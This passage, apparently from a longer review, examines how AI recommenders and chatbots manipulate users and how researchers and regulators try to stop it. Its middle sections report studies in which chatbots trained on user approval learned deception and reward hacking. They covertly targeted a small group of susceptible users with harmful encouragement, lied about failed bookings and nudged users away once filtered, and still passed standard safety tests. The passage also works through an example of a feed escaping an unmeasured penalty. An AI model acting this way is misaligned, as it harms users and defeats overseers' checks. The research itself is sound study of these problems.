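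These figures are useful for deciding where to look. We would expect only about five cases among 6,300 people with one conversation each, so few experiments could find something this rare. But an audit has no control group, so it can't show what users would have believed without the chatbot. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot agrees, and by the end he is certain. The transcript would be the same whether he would have become certain anyway or a friend would have talked him out of it. The transcript also ends when he closes the window, so the audit can't show whether he still believed it a week later.

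Audits of feeds have the same weakness. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* compares what X's algorithm promotes with users' own values, and finds that it often promotes posts that conflict with them, especially for Democrats. This may be because Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm shows them more of what they reply to. If so, the algorithm is wrongly treating behaviour as evidence of preference, but the researchers want an experiment to test this.

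### Obstacles these studies share

In most of the experiments, measurement ended with the treatment. But Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. An evaluation that ended on the first day would not have shown that most of the 13-point shift in attitudes was temporary. But people may talk to a chatbot hundreds of times a year, and nobody yet knows whether the small remaining effects add up.

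Influence can also spill over into the control group. Suppose a feed makes its users 10 points more hostile to their opponents, and their posts make their friends in the control group 4 points more hostile. The measured difference is 6 points, although the feed added 10. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate such effects. They expect a ranking that calmed everyone on a platform to have a larger effect than their experiment suggests, because calmer users share calmer posts and politicians and journalists might adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but testing it would mean randomising whole communities instead of individuals, which takes far more people.

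Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, as they did in the town where gardeners and believers swapped places. In the experiment on X, 33.4% of people who stayed on the chronological feed held anti-Zelensky views, compared with 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithm. The algorithm could have changed the minds of anywhere from about 7.5% to 74% of people. At the low end, it turned 7.5% against him and affected nobody else. At the high end, it won over all of the 33.4% who would otherwise have held anti-Zelensky views, and turned a different 40.9% against him. The high end is hardly believable, but we can't tell from these percentages where in the range the true figure lies. Researchers can narrow the range by comparing subgroups, such as people who began with different opinions, but only for traits they measured.

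Finally, there may be no unexposed population to compare with. Three quarters of the participants on X were already using the algorithmic feed, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The few who have never used either are likely to differ from other people in age, work and interests, so they make a poor control group. Companies could help by giving a new product to a random selection of people first and measuring their attitudes for a year or more before releasing it to the rest. Even then, the people still waiting would keep using existing feeds and chatbots.

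## Attempts to prevent manipulation

A company can learn from an experiment that its product has changed people, but only after the change has happened. Researchers and lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to prevent manipulation. Some change the objective a system maximises, some filter or penalise its actions, and some write rules in ordinary language.

### Removing the reward for changing people

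Nobody could write a convincing reward function for a person's political opinions, so *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training the system with a reward that doesn't count its effect on those opinions.

They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. For the gardening man's feed, the delicate part, z, could be his tastes, while the rest of the state, s, could include how often he opens the app. The method has four steps:

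1. Draw a causal diagram and erase every path by which the feed's actions could affect his later tastes.
2. Choose a default action, such as showing a random video, and predict how his tastes would develop after it. Call this course z̄.
3. Score each possible action by the total reward it would bring if his tastes followed z̄ whatever the feed did.
4. Take the action with the highest score in the real world, observe his actual tastes, and begin again from there.

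An ordinary system picks the action a that maximises E[U(a, z_a)], where U is the total reward and z_a is how the user's tastes would actually develop after a. The new system maximises E[U(a, z̄)]. Farquhar and his co-authors call this a *path-specific objective*, because an action gets credit only for its effects along the permitted paths.

Suppose that on Monday the man would watch a gardening video for 30 minutes or a conspiracy video for 20. If he watches the conspiracy video, he will want more conspiracy videos and watch them for 60 minutes on Tuesday. Otherwise, he will watch gardening videos for 30 minutes on Tuesday.

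| Monday's video | Monday's minutes | Tuesday's minutes, real tastes | Ordinary total | Tuesday's minutes, default tastes | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Conspiracies | 20 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The ordinary feed shows him conspiracies, while the path-specific feed, which has no instrumental control incentive over his tastes, shows him gardening. The method is also more flexible than a short horizon, because the feed can still plan ahead to win the man's loyalty with good recommendations. Unlike a penalty for departing from the null policy, it doesn't discourage a philosophy lesson, since the system isn't penalized when the student's values change.

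Now suppose the conspiracy video would keep him watching for 31 minutes on Monday instead of 20. Its path-specific total is 31 + 30 = 61, one minute more than gardening, so the feed shows it. His tastes then change just as they would have under the ordinary feed. On Tuesday the feed detects that he likes conspiracy videos and shows him another. The feed has changed his tastes without any incentive to do so, because removing an arrow from the diagram doesn't remove the effect it represents.

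Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the last step with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long path. But if the agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then deliberately takes the short path.

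They regard this as useful flexibility, and in many settings it is. It is more worrying in a recommender, which would keep showing conspiracy theories to a man it had accidentally led to believe them. The objective gives the recommender no reason to undo the damage, just as it gives the agent no reason to pull anyone out of the river.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal, meaning more likely to return, and users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate. They predicted the default course of preferences in three ways: by simulating a random recommender, by assuming that favourite topics become slightly more favoured, and by freezing preferences as they were. With each prediction, the method slowed the drift in preferences,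 with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. Preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when recommendations were completely random.

The method therefore protects people only if their tastes are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing those tastes are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political preferences may be stable, because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also say this could fail if the content that most interests a person radicalises them, as seems to have happened to the gardening man.

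Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. If a maths app's designers treat everything in a pupil's mind as delicate, the app isn't rewarded for teaching. If they include only the pupil's tastes, the app could still be rewarded for the effects of false beliefs. Developers also generally can't measure path-specific effects by experiment, except for effects that take a single step, so they have to simulate the person or make further assumptions.

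### Training on users' approval

Another approach is to let users rate each answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so that they can mark down anything manipulative. This protects them only if they notice the manipulation, and mind it, before they rate the answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on such ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose makers had already trained it to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. In each round the chatbot talked to users and collected ratings. The training then made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The researchers set up four kinds of conversation:

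| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not admitting that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making the choice and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

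The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Most people seeking help would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from background information and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

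Training on user approval can reward a chatbot for targeting even a small minority of users. Suppose that out of 100 users, 98 approve only of good advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 approvals and giving everyone encouragement earns two, but a chatbot that tells the two groups apart earns all 100. An evaluator who samples its conversations at random will still see good advice 98% of the time. Standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) missed the problem, as the chatbot scored no worse after training with 2% susceptible users than before.

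One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving this model a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to steer people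 away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to detect with the filter, and would probably be harder for a user to notice too.

The researchers chose the situations and wrote the rules that determined users' approval, and they concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic. We therefore can't infer from the study how often a commercial chatbot would learn such behaviour. It does show that a fairly weak training method can find a small group of susceptible users without being designed to do so.

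### Approval from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test on the public, with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

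Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" rose from 0.72% of responses to 2.8%. This is hardly sinister, but training with real users had taught the chatbot a way to collect hearts that had little to do with serving them better.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have similar faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot in public use, reports that people seldom reward a clarifying question but reward the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings learns to give wordy answers instead of asking questions. People also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewards flattery. After a failed trial, the developers stopped training directly on the ratings. They now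 use them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers, so the model is optimized less strongly for them.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, which examined over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated, gives more direct evidence about manipulation. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that the chatbot had actually distorted someone's values or actions, probably because those signs often included regret. People give low ratings to influence they come to regret, but someone who leaves a conversation wrongly convinced that his neighbours are spying on him does not yet see a reason to rate it badly.

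These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had it choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite bad answers. Choosing from more responses did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the model was a better guide than raw approval but did little to reduce the problem.

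Competition for customers or votes can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In most cases the models won more often but also misled more often, despite instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8% (a relative increase of 189%). Disinformation fell in the other model's posts.

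El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and 56% preferred the trained model's version to the original. By their measure, training had raised that model's rate of misrepresentation from 2.3% to 2.6%. A rise that small can't explain most of the advantage, so the model must mainly have learned to sell in other ways, some of which may have been honest.

Researchers have since proposed rewards that are harder to exploit. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. If a chatbot starts saying goodbye to get heart reactions, developers can look for the behaviour responsible and penalise the chatbot for it, but they still have to recognise which behaviours are bad signs.

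*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) removes the user's approval from the reward. It uses a method called the Bayesian truth serum, in which a model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with a prediction of what the others will say. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and when the other answers are honest, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0, while one that merely repeats the user's view has a negative expected reward once the group is large enough. It notes that this ordering alone doesn't determine where training will end up. The proof also covers only agreement with a view the user has stated, so it doesn't apply to a guilt trip like the one Janice's father used.

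### What a penalty on measured change leaves out

A company could instead measure how much its system changes people's preferences and penalise it for doing so, as was done with the simulated recommender. But the penalty would miss any change the company couldn't measure, just as the filter on booking conversations removed the lies it could recognise and left the nudges.

Suppose the gardening man's feed has six places to fill each evening. A conspiracy video earns 5 extra minutes of viewing later on and raises his interest in conspiracies by 1 point, which the company measures with a survey. A video of strangers quarrelling earns 4 extra minutes and raises his appetite for quarrels by 2 points, which the survey doesn't ask about. An ordinary video earns no extra minutes and changes nothing. The feed maximises

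extra minutes − λ × measured shift

where λ is the size of the penalty. A conspiracy video is therefore worth 5 − λ and a quarrel is always worth 4, so the feed switches to quarrels as soon as λ is greater than 1.

| Penalty λ | What the feed shows | Extra minutes | Measured shift | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Six conspiracy videos | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Six quarrels | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 100 | Six quarrels | 24 | 0 | 12 |

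The survey now shows no influence from the feed, but the total shift has doubled if we count a point of either taste equally. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the feed already incurs none.

A penalty doesn't always fail in this way. If each quarrel also raised the man's interest in conspiracies by half a point, the survey would detect the change, and a quarrel would be worth 4 − λ/2. With λ at 10, both kinds of video would have a negative value and the feed would show ordinary ones. So a measure works best when people's other tastes tend to change along with the ones it covers. Developers rarely know whether this is the case, and a system that searches widely enough will tend to find tastes that change independently.

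Path-specific objectives avoid the penalty, but they cover only the traits that designers list as delicate. If the designers list the man's interest in conspiracies and forget his appetite for quarrels, the feed still has an incentive to encourage the quarrels. Adding questions to the survey or items to the list reduces such omissions but doesn't eliminate them.

Developers could also keep some measures of manipulation out of training and use them only as a check. The check then stays informative for longer, because the model isn't trained to pass it. But a company that keeps trying new versions until one passes is slowly optimising against the check as well.

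### Rules stated in words

A written rule can cover methods that nobody thought to measure, because a person interprets it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. For the ban to apply, the technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025.

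The baseline is the decision the person would have made without the technique. This is narrower than a baseline of inaction, since a chatbot may change someone's mind to any extent by fair means. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The guidelines also acknowledge that a system may learn manipulative techniques without its maker intending it, for instance by gaming human feedback. National authorities enforce the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts have the final word.

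In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that an earlier draft of the Act protected behaviour but not preferences, and the final wording has the same focus. They argue that a system could distort what people want now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when the two would be hard to connect. The gardening man might watch conspiracy videos for a year before making a decision that a regulator would recognise as distorted.

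They would extend the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. This would cover the feed sooner, at least if its effect counted as purposeful, but it would be harder to apply. A regulator can compare a decision with the one a person would probably have made, but identifying an undistorted preference requires one of the baselines already shown to be problematic. Their definition of an informed decision has a similar difficulty, because one of its four requirements is that nobody manipulated the person. They define manipulation separately, by incentive, intent and covertness, but warn against relying too heavily on covertness.

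In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time but doubts it will prevent them in long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help, and Krook cites evidence that it can even increase their trust.

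AI companies have also written rules against manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It says that influence is a warning sign if the model would not be comfortable disclosing it or the person would be upset to discover it. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised during 2025, tells the company's models not to steer users to serve the model's own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

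Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, regulates what a model is able to do. It sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm on a large scale. None of these documents names a baseline, but each implies one:

| Rule | Implied baseline | Who judges a breach |
|---|---|---|
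| EU AI Act | The decision the person would have taken without the technique | National authorities and courts |
| Anthropic's constitution | What the person would accept if they knew how the model was influencing them | The model as it answers, and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | What an assistant with no agenda would have said | The model as it answers, and OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | What people would believe and do without the model's influence | Google DeepMind |

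Suppose a restaurant chatbot showed Dora only the reviews that her acquaintance picked. OpenAI's rule fits this case well because it mentions selective emphasis. Anthropic's also fits, because Dora would be annoyed to find out. The Act probably doesn't apply, because a bad dinner isn't significant harm.

A chatbot that talked Janice out of going to Brazil by dwelling on her parents' fear would be harder to judge. It would hide nothing and the fear would be real, so the verdict under Anthropic's rule would depend on whether the fear was relevant to her decision. The verdict under OpenAI's rule would depend on whether the chatbot had an agenda. People who disagree about her father would probably disagree about the chatbot for the same reasons.

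The companies also judge their own products and can rewrite their rules. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its models' most dangerous capabilities, and left it to its other rules. A regulator is more independent but has less information. To show that a feed changed what the gardening man decided, it would need the company's records and some estimate of what he would have done without the feed. Usually only the company can run the experiment that would produce that estimate.
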